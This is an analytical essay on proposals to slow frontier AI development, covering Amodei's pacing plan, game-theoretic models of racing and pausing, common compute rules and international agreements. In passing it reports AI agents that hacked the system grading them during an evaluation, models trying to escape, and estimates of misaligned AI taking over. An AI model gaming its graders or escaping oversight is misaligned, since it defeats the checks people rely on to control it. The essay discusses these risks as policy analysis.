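Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks this would greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to work on alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use it for more careful operations, alignment, interpretability and longer testing. He thinks slowing down in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a significant way, and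 researchers can learn much more about safety from current models.

Amodei's condition for slowing AI development is that democracies stay ahead. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He therefore wants to keep advanced chips from China and to stop Chinese labs from stealing or distilling American models. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* reports that he called the possibility that China won't slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. In November, he again rejected a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

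The United States can't slow down for a year or two by itself and stay ahead of China, because its lead is only six to nine months. China would have to slow down too, either by agreement or because it lacks chips. Amodei wants to pursue both an agreement and export controls on chips, though the controls may make China less willing to agree.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it would last, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination. If a brief Chinese lead would do limited harm, democracies could give up more of their own lead for safety than Amodei allows.

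### How other executives replied

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

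Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter, and Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026) adds Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Parekh counts Jensen Huang of Nvidia as a dissenter, although Huang spoke two days before the essay came out. Many employees already supported pacing. In July, more than 1,300 people at frontier companies had asked the US government to prepare for it through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP).

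The executives committed to very little in these replies. OpenAI's promise about evaluators was specific, but none of the executives said how many months their company would give up.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but argues that Anthropic shouldn't set the pace because it is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. This is a good argument against letting Anthropic decide how much slowing is enough, but a weaker one against slowing down, since only a company that is ahead has a lead to spend.

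### How much safety a lead might buy

In a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, roughly estimated a 40 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over. If Anthropic led by three months, he thought the chance would be perhaps 20 percent. He expected the risk to be substantially lower if the leader had a lead of two or three years and used it well for safety, but he considered such a lead unlikely.

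Greenblatt doubts that current methods could control AI far more capable than people. As he understands it, the companies that think about this problem mainly hope to improve the methods in time by using AI to automate safety research. A lead would give a company time to do this research before it builds more capable AI.

His percentages are personal judgements, and the difference between 40 and 20 percent doesn't measure the value of three months. The lower figure also assumes that Anthropic is in the lead, which he calls an optimistic case for Anthropic.

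Greenblatt's 2025 post "Plans A, B, C, and D" describes what to do under different levels of political support. Each plan assumes a different amount of time for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which makes lead time a national security priority | 1 to 3 years |
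| C | The leading company, without much government help | Months, but less than a year |
| D | A few employees of a leading company that mostly ignores the risk | Almost none |

Amodei's year or two falls within Plan B, so a lead that long probably needs strong support from the US government. A company acting alone could carry out Plan C at best. Since models have typically held first place for only about seven weeks, such a company would have far less than a year to spend.

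Greenblatt also suggests that democracies could spend compute instead of time, using only as much for capability research as their rivals do and putting the rest into safety. If American labs had ten times China's compute, they could put nine-tenths of it into safety research and still have as much as China for capability research.

He sees two problems with this. Once AI does most AI research, progress may be so fast that cutting research compute five- or tenfold would gain little calendar time. Labs' security is also weak enough that the most capable spies could steal their best models, which would erase the country's lead in models.

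### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

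Amodei wants the leader to slow down, whereas under this clause the follower stops competing. The leader could then slow down without losing its lead, and the follower's researchers could help with the safety work. But OpenAI would have to judge whether its rival was value-aligned, and it would have a strong commercial reason to decide that it wasn't. Leadership among companies also changes so often that two labs could each reasonably believe they were ahead. Even if OpenAI did stop, the leader would still face its other competitors. Altman's reply to Amodei, as Reece quotes it, doesn't mention the clause.

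### When a leader would choose to pause

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks whether firms that care only about profit would ever slow down unless a government made them. In its model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total progress it has made, and the more capable firm sets the frontier.

A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. *D* is the frontier's distance above the threshold, and *G* is the gap between the two firms.

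A disaster can happen only above the threshold, where it can strike at any time, with a hazard rate that grows with *D*. A constant hazard rate of 0.5 a year means a 39 percent chance of disaster within a year. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. After a pause begins, the danger continues until safety catches up, because the existing models are still above the threshold.

A firm's profit grows at rate *α* when the firm advances at full speed, and its rival advancing at full speed reduces that growth by *β*. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more if they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy, in which both firms always go at full speed, with a pacing strategy, which works as follows:

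- The firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- The leader may race a little further, but then it pauses until safety or its rival catches up. If safety catches up first, the leader moves forward at speed *g*, staying exactly on the threshold, while the rival closes the gap.
- Once the firms are level, they race if they are below the threshold, move at speed *g* if they are on it, and pause if they are a moderate distance above it.

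Even under the pacing strategy, a leader that is too far above the threshold won't pause at all, because it would lose too much growth and be exposed to disaster for too long while it waited. The follower never slows down, unlike in OpenAI's charter. Fudenberg and Koh explain that if the follower did, the leader would be less willing to wait.

The equilibrium strategy depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would cause a firm the same loss as the changing hazard it would face if it raced from the threshold. The last two columns of the table use *α* = 2 and *β* = 1.

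| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | If *g* = 0.5 | If *g* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only | Above 1 | Above 0.2 |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that two firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller, racing is worth the danger to them. The upper limit is the growth a firm loses by slowing down while its rival races. If the hazard is larger, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

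Between the limits, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *g* is 0.5, the effective hazard is 0.9, the leader is on the threshold, and its rival is 0.1 behind. The first and last payoffs below are theirs, and the middle one follows from the same formulas. Each payoff is total future profit, discounted and adjusted for the risk of disaster, per unit of the leader's current profit.

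| What the leader does | What happens once the rival catches up | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races from the start | It never catches up | 0.345 |
| Slows down | Both firms pace | 0.370 |
| Slows down | Both firms race | 0.340 |

A leader that slows down gains about 7 percent if its rival cooperates and loses about 1.5 percent if it doesn't. With these numbers, the leader should slow down if it thinks the chance of cooperation is a little more than one in six. The real odds could be much worse, but a leader doesn't need to be certain of its rival before slowing down.

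Faster safety research makes firms more willing to pace, because they give up less growth by staying at the threshold. When *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the hazard at which pacing becomes possible falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A government that wants firms to slow down could therefore start by paying for safety research.

The model also shows the danger of relying on self-interest. If *g* is 0.5 and a period is a year, both firms would race at a constant hazard of 0.4, which means a one-in-three chance of disaster every year. Few people outside the firms would accept that risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they counted some of the harm to society.

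### A worked example

Suppose *g* is 0.5, and the leader is 3 units above the safety threshold and 2 units ahead of its rival. One unit is the progress a racing firm makes in one period.

If the leader pauses, the safety threshold takes *D*/*g* = 3/0.5 = 6 periods to reach the leader's level. The rival moves at speed 1, so it closes the gap of 2 in 2 periods. By then the threshold has risen by 1, and both firms are still 2 units above it, so both would have to stay paused for another 4 periods. The leader's lead therefore covers only a third of the wait, and the rest depends on the rival pausing too.

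The next table adds an invented hazard rate of 0.02 for each unit above the threshold.

| Course of events | Distance above safety after 2 periods | After 6 periods | Chance of disaster within 6 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses, and the rival joins it after catching up | 2 | 0 | 16% |
| Leader pauses for 2 periods, then both race | 2 | 4 | 29% |
| Both race from the start | 4 | 6 | 42% |

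Even if the rival refuses to join, the leader's pause reduces the chance of disaster from 42 to 29 percent over these six periods. But the leader loses its whole lead, and the danger keeps growing afterwards. Firms with the profits in the previous example would race anyway, since the hazard is small compared with the growth they would give up.

A leader can finish the wait before its rival arrives only if *D*/*g* is no larger than *G*, which means *D* can be at most *gG*. With a lead of 2 and a *g* of 0.5, it has to pause by the time it is 1 unit above the threshold.

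The same rule gives a rough idea of how large a safety gap the American lead over China would give time to close. If safety research moved at half the speed of capability research, a lead of six to nine months would let American developers wait for safety to catch up without falling behind China, provided their models were no more than three to four and a half months of capability progress beyond what is safe. Nobody can measure this gap, because safety and capability have no common scale.

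### Whether the right moment ever comes

A sceptic could say that companies will always find a reason to wait a little longer before they spend their lead on safety, such as that the danger isn't proven yet or that their lead is too small.

Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports this suspicion. A leader already above the threshold can sometimes earn the most by racing a bit further before it pauses. In one of their examples, the leader does so, then lets its rival catch up, and both wait for safety to progress. So a company that says "not yet" may honestly intend to pause. But if safety is far enough behind, the leader never pauses, so a company that keeps delaying could reach a point where it no longer has a reason to stop.

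Amodei's argument about 2023 is a reason not to pause too early, because researchers need capable models to study. But the same sacrifice will gain less time once AI does most of the research, so Greenblatt's point about automated research is a reason not to wait too long. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has begun, the best time to slow down is probably now or soon.

That still leaves the decision to the company. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. A company could make such a promise more credible by naming in advance the evidence that would make it stop, such as a particular failed safety test, and letting outsiders judge whether that evidence had appeared.

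### Hidden progress

A rival could also promise to pace and then race in secret. Fudenberg and Koh study this by adding a lag *L* between when a firm develops a model and when it deploys the model and its rival sees it. A firm that cheats can race undetected for that long, so it has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) by the time its rival finds out and starts racing.

A longer lag makes cheating more tempting. The formula gives the longest lag at which pacing is sustainable. The table assumes a constant hazard, an *α* of 2, a *β* of 1, a *g* of 0.5, a discount rate of 3, and one-year periods.

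| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which firms will pace |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None, because they prefer to race anyway |
| 0.6 | About 1 month |
| 0.7 | About 2 months |
| 0.9 | About 7 months |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Secrecy therefore matters most at moderate hazards. Firms race at low hazards even if they can see everything their rivals do, and at very high hazards cheating is too dangerous for the cheater to be worthwhile, even in secret. American labs often keep their strongest models in-house for months, which in this example is long enough to prevent pacing at a hazard of 0.6 or 0.7.

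Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten or remove the lag. But thezvi reports that labs haven't given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison with banking, where regulators also place supervisors inside companies. Those supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR can't.

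In the model, the penalty for cheating is that the rival starts racing again. This penalty needs no government, which partly answers Karpf. However, evaluators would have to be free to tell rivals what they found, or at least that a company had broken its promise. A rival that took the danger to society seriously might also prefer not to race, which would weaken the threat.

Secret progress by Chinese labs is harder to deal with, since embedded evaluators would need Beijing's consent. IFP recommends that the US government use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures and develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. Until such measures exist, American officials would have to estimate Chinese progress from public models and intelligence, and if a lab hid a model, they could wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

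Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a model poses no danger until a firm deploys it, which is too optimistic. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage during an evaluation, while trying to hack the system that graded them. A lab that raced in secret could cause a disaster before its rivals knew it had stopped pacing.

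## The case for a common rule that makes every developer pay

A company that slows down alone may lose first place to a less careful rival, so some people conclude that a common rule should make every frontier developer pay for safety at once. If all of them slow down equally, none has to give up its place. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argued that democratic governments, rather than any single company, should make decisions about the pace of AI.

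### Five factors that make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues describe careful AI development as a collective action problem. All companies would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to gain by taking less. To cooperate, a company only has to keep its safety spending at an acceptable level, and it can still compete in every other way. Five factors make cooperation more likely.

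1. Trust is high, so each company expects the others to take care too.
2. The shared upside is large, because everyone gains a lot if they all take care.
3. Exposure is low, so a company loses little if it takes care and its rivals don't.
4. The advantage from cheating is small, even when everyone else takes care.
5. The shared downside is large, because everyone suffers if nobody takes care.

An invented example with two companies shows how the factors work. Each company gets 3 if both take care and 1 if neither does. If only one takes care, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 4. Each company therefore gets 1 more by being careless, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. If the shared upside of taking care rose from 3 to 5, a company would take care if it thought its rival would probably do the same. A fine of 2 for carelessness would make care the better choice whatever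 the rival did, so neither company would need to trust the other.

That is the main attraction of a binding rule. Askell and colleagues think drug companies don't compete by cutting back on safety because regulators, courts and customers already make it expensive to sell unsafe products. Voluntary schemes have a mixed record. The American nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose penalties.

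Close competition makes cooperation harder, as in the racing model of Armstrong and his co-authors. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating later. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the contest more like a single round, with no chance to retaliate.

### The prize and the ignored danger

Gan (2026) tries to quantify the difference between a race and a common rule. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, posted the preprint, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, in November 2026. Its main inputs are assumptions, so its percentages are not forecasts.

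In the model, three labs each divide their compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do all machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research and 5 percent for safety research, and the period lasts 18 months.

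The labs are competing for a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning it against a rival by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

Each month also carries a hazard of catastrophe, both from using a capable model and from training a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes all later models less dangerous. A year of it at the 5 percent share cuts the later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been, so a delay can reduce the total danger even though the danger lasts longer.

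A catastrophe at one of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. A lab that speeds up therefore bears only a third of the loss it may cause the industry and ignores the rest, but it keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner.

Gan combines these motives in one formula. Add up the monthly hazards over the takeoff period, and call the amount by which one more month of delay at every lab would lower that total *V*. In a race, each lab slows down until *V* falls to

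*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they prefer earlier profits. The prize is a share *π* of everything the labs stand to gain, and *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning it. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of 0.5, the result is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

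If the three labs had to move together, no lab could gain on another, and they would take into account the whole danger to the industry. Their only reason to hurry would be the discount rate, so they would keep adding months until *V* fell to 0.25 percent. In a race, they stop adding months when *V* is still 33 times as high.

### What a common rule achieves in the model

The table shows the main results. The two approximate times come from putting the labs' research shares into Gan's formula for arrival dates.

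| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| All three race, but each spends 25 percent on safety | 75% | About 16 months | 53.6% |
| One lab restrains itself | 0.06%, with its rivals at 35% | About 20 months for its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
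| A common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Raising the safety share alone has a limited effect because labs respond by going faster. When each lab devotes 25 percent of its compute to safety, the race becomes less dangerous, so the labs put all their remaining compute into capability research and stop serving customers. Combining the same safety share with a common rule on speed lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 percent.

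One lab's restraint reduces risk by about a quarter as much as the common rule would. If one lab cuts capability research to 0.06 percent, the share that would be best for all three labs together, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. Risk then falls from 75 to 57 percent. That would still be an enormous reduction if the numbers were right, so the result doesn't make unilateral restraint pointless. But a voluntary agreement to follow the common rule wouldn't last in this model, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

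In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep it. But under the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh studied, firms react to each other over time, so a leader's pause can persuade its rival to slow down later. Gan may therefore underestimate what one lab can achieve.

In the model, full openness works as well as a common rule. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so none would race for the prize. Each lab's research would also speed up all three labs, so each would bear the full danger its own work adds. They would slow to the same 0.06 percent without anyone setting a limit.

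This result depends on an assumption that favours openness. Gan averages the three labs' research instead of adding it up, so labs that share everything move no faster than a lab working alone. Three labs that read each other's work might well progress faster than that. Gan also notes that labs publish late and keep some findings to themselves, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

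### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies how AI may develop. AI Futures Project offers both figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will take off and how hard it will be to align. Gan then chose the value of *κ* that makes racing labs spend 50 percent on capability research, so the model can't test whether the prize really makes labs race that hard.

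It is also uncertain how much of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule comes from the prize and how much from the ignored danger. Removing the prize closes 91 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first, but only 39 percent if labs already count the full danger of their own research. The race requires both causes, since labs would spend less than 4 percent of their compute on capability research if either were removed.

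Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race, and the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. If the starting chance is below about 12 percent, however, no value of *κ* fits, because the other two reasons alone would make the labs race even harder than Gan assumed. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates aren't conditional on a fast takeoff.

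The 69-month figure depends on an even less plausible assumption, that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do with it. Over 69 months, compute would grow about 2,900-fold, so 0.06 percent of a lab's compute at the end would be more than all the compute it had at the start. Companies might not keep buying chips at that rate if their models barely improved, and the takeoff would then last much longer.

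The model also leaves out most of the people affected. Including the patients who would wait longer for new medicines would favor a shorter delay, while including the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the labs would favor a longer one. The claim that a common rule reduces risk more than one lab's restraint is therefore easier to believe than any particular length of delay.

### Proposals for American developers

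According to the Institute for Progress, "Pacing the Frontier", the July letter from employees of frontier companies, rests on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. The Institute thinks some evidence supports the first claim, while the other two depend more on qualitative arguments.

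The letter sets no limit on anyone's speed, and the Institute calls the word "pacing" vague. It suggests deciding in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous and at what point. A company that crossed that threshold would move compute and staff to safety work or to spreading existing AI. The Institute also wants policies that don't systematically disadvantage cautious companies, a condition that a common rule can meet but a voluntary pause can't.

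The AI Futures Project responded to the letter with four more specific options for the US government.

1. Companies temporarily stop improving their frontier models, for example by using all their compute to serve customers.
2. Each company spends at least 70 percent of its compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research.
3. Companies may use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
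4. Outside assessors estimate how much danger each company creates, and the government sets a maximum.

The second option addresses the overlap between safety and capability research by requiring companies to publish the code and results of the work that counts towards the 25 percent, with a few exceptions. A company could still pass off capability research as safety work, but it would pay for all of it and its rivals would get the results for free. The AI Futures Project would start with about 5 percent and raise the figure once the system worked.

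It considers the fourth option the best in principle. In its example, a cap of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies reduces the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent. It acknowledges that this is an enormous risk to allow, and compares it with the American limit for aircraft of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

The total risk under a monthly cap also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. If each of the three companies runs a 1 percent risk every month, the chance of disaster is 42 percent after 18 months but 60 percent after 30. The government would have to lower the cap if the rule made the dangerous period longer.

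Proposals that industry supports are less demanding. OpenAI's blueprint would require every developer to submit each frontier model for a government test before release, but not to act on the result. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the testers couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline.

### The White House accord

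On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. The companies also promised an independent external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. They will meet regularly to set safety standards.

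The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It also sets no speed limit, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. Even if the audits led every lab to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only to 53.6 percent. The signatories say it may make sense to turn the four steps into law later, which would make the audits compulsory but still let companies choose their own speed.

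This may undervalue the audits. An auditor who discovers that an AI model is trying to escape could prevent a disaster at any speed, and Gan's model doesn't include such discoveries. The accord's weakness is that no one has to publish what the auditors find, and a company that ignores them faces no penalty.

### When a foreign rival is outside the rule

An American rule wouldn't bind Chinese developers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds to its model a foreign rival that starts six months behind and races at full speed. If American labs cut their capability research to 0.06 percent, the rival would overtake them after about 13.6 months, before the 69 months were over.

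The leader has more room to slow down than its six-month lead suggests, because a rival that learns from the leader also slows down when there is less to learn. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. Combined with the six-month lead, this estimate implies that the rival gets about 81 percent of its early progress from the leader's work.

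The choice of rule then matters a great deal. The next table gives the chance of a catastrophe in either country while the foreign rival keeps racing. Gan assumes that the danger ends everywhere once either country completes the takeoff.

| What the leading country does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races too | 80% |
| Spends 2.5 percent of compute on capability research and 5 percent on safety | 57% |
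| Spends 5 percent on capability research and 25 percent on safety | 41% |
| Allows only older models in AI research | 87% |
| Sets a ceiling on monthly risk | 97% |

The rule that does best here has the same shares as the AI Futures Project's second option. The project's preferred option, a risk ceiling, leads to worse results than having no rule. A ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous. The AI Futures Project considers that an advantage, but the slowdown also gives an unrestrained rival time to catch up with equally dangerous models. Gan's ceiling is a simplified version of the proposal, which would let the United States relax the ceiling if China sped up. Still, a government should probably not adopt a strict ceiling until it knows what China will do.

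### Plan A and the time an agreement has

The AI Futures Project would prefer an international rule. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes one called Plan A and presents it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Like the Plan A in Ryan Greenblatt's list, it depends on a strong international agreement. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040.

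Under the plan, each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers would train models only in audited clusters and publish all their AI research. Axios' *First look* (2026) says the plan would also spread power among more companies and countries. Even with the slowdown, the economy would change quickly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says only 8 percent of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development have criticised the plan because they don't believe superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

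Gan asks how long such a pause could last if either country might cheat. In the example, each government gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it races secretly and gets away with it. If the other side catches the cheating in time, it starts racing again and the cheater gets only 1. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. But at that level, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, and many governments would want a better chance of catching it.

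Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the later a cheat starts, the faster it could catch up. A cheat that starts when the pause begins needs 12 months, one that starts after a year needs 8.6, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Inspectors therefore have to find violations sooner as the pause goes on, which costs more. Each government values cooperation at 1.5 more than racing, so neither will spend more than that on inspections. With Gan's numbers, the cost of inspections reaches that limit after 18.9 months.

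| Change to the example | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to start racing again | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The rival has as much compute as the leader | Never |

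Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, far longer than any of these. But the dates depend on payoffs that Gan made up, and they exist only because compute keeps growing. If the two countries also agreed to stop adding chips, catching up would still take 12 months however long the pause had lasted. Plan A addresses the build-up of unused compute differently, by making sure each side could destroy the other's. The new American dialogue with China would be a natural place to discuss limits on chips as well as on training.

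The threat to start racing again also has to be believable, so a government that thinks a race would be suicidal can't rely on that threat to enforce a pause. In the example, a race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. If the chance were 80 percent, a country that caught the other cheating would at first rather fall behind than race, so the threat wouldn't deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough for the threat to work, but the agreement could then hold only until month 10.4.

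An agreement between two countries would also leave out every other country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and that countries without a certificate get no advanced chips. This would give countries a reason to join, provided the chip-making countries agreed not to sell to those without a certificate.

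### How to divide the burden

A rule that binds every developer can still divide the required contributions in different ways. Suppose three developers have 100, 60 and 40 units of compute, and a rule requires them to put a total of 50 units into safety research. Suppose also that the largest developer creates 60 percent of the danger, the middle one, which is careful, creates 10 percent, and the smallest, which is careless, creates 30 percent.

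| Rule | Developer with 100 | Developer with 60 | Developer with 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount each | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Same percentage of compute | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Ability to pay, with the first 20 units exempt | 28.6 | 14.3 | 7.1 |
| Contribution to the danger | 30 | 5 | 15 |

Asking each developer for the same amount is hardest on small ones. Here the smallest would give up 42 percent of its compute and the largest 17 percent.

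Requiring the same percentage from every developer is fairer and the easiest to check, since auditors only have to measure how developers use their compute. The AI Futures Project adds that a government couldn't easily use such a rule to punish a company it dislikes. The drawback is that careful developers must contribute at the same rate as careless ones.

Charging according to ability to pay follows the same reasoning as "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the UN's climate convention. It would suit an agreement that included poorer countries. Among frontier companies, it puts most of the burden on the largest, which may also have the most dangerous models. But compute is an imperfect guide to danger, and in the example the careful middle developer pays twice as much as the careless small one.

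Charging each developer according to how much it adds to the danger gives the best incentives, because a developer can pay less by becoming safer. For instance, all companies might switch to a safer method that needs ten times as much compute. But somebody has to estimate the danger, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure the assessors. METR already assesses some companies' risks but doesn't yet express them as numbers.

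Equal percentages therefore seem the best starting point. Governments could move towards charging developers according to the danger they pose as assessors get better at measuring it. The AI Futures Project recommends roughly this order for American developers.

### Whether common rules protect incumbents

Companies that already lead may welcome a rule that makes everyone else slow down. If all developers slow equally, whoever was ahead when the rule began stays ahead. Testing also has fixed costs. The $25 million testing programme in Scott Alexander's estimate would hardly matter to the largest companies, but it would add 5 percent to the cost of a $500 million training run.

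Large companies are also better placed to influence the rules. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (August 2026) reported on complaints about secrecy in the week when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met officials at the White House. A small developer can't prepare for rules it isn't allowed to read, or object if its larger rivals have shaped them.

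A common rule also raises an antitrust problem. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is a collective action problem for companies too, and that the law rightly stops them from solving it because customers benefit from low prices. They think a race to cut safety is different because it harms the public. But the same agreement can prevent that harm and also restrict competition that benefits customers. In Gan's model, the common rule is the research share that maximizes the labs' joint profit, which is what a cartel would choose. Gan suggests treating agreements about research speed and safety differently from agreements about prices or output.

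Incumbents could use the model to argue against newcomers. If competition for the prize stays the same, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four. But each new lab brings its own full supply of compute, so the figures don't show what would happen if more labs shared the same number of chips.

The usual reply to the objection is that most companies would be exempt. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) would apply its rules only to the most advanced systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to develop and come from five to ten American firms. A start-up that builds an app on another company's model would have no obligations. Requiring a share of compute instead of a fixed programme of tests would also remove much of the disadvantage for smaller frontier developers, and they would not need to repeat safety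 research that others had published.

That answers the objection for ordinary start-ups, but not for a company that is about to reach the frontier. It would have to slow down just when it had a chance to overtake the leaders. Exempting it would be risky, because its models would be about as dangerous as theirs and it might have less experience of controlling them. Lawmakers can at least write the rules in public, set the threshold by what a model can do, and let a government body decide who has crossed it, so that the leading companies don't control how much competition they face.

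## How much a leader should pay, and what leaders have paid

A proposal for a leader to pay for safety has to name an amount, whether a common rule imposes the payment or a company makes it voluntarily. The best-known proposals set the amount as a share of a research budget, a country's income, or profits that no company has earned yet.

### A third of the research budget

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They based the figure on a judgement about priorities rather than a calculation.

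Anthropic seems to be well below a third. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) reports the company's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute during one week of 2026. A third would be more than five times as much. The comparison is rough, since a budget also covers salaries and "ethical use" is broader than safety research. A third is also far more than the 1 to 2 percent that Scott Alexander expected disclosure and testing rules to add to training costs.

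### A share of national income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from what people will pay to avoid dying. He notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

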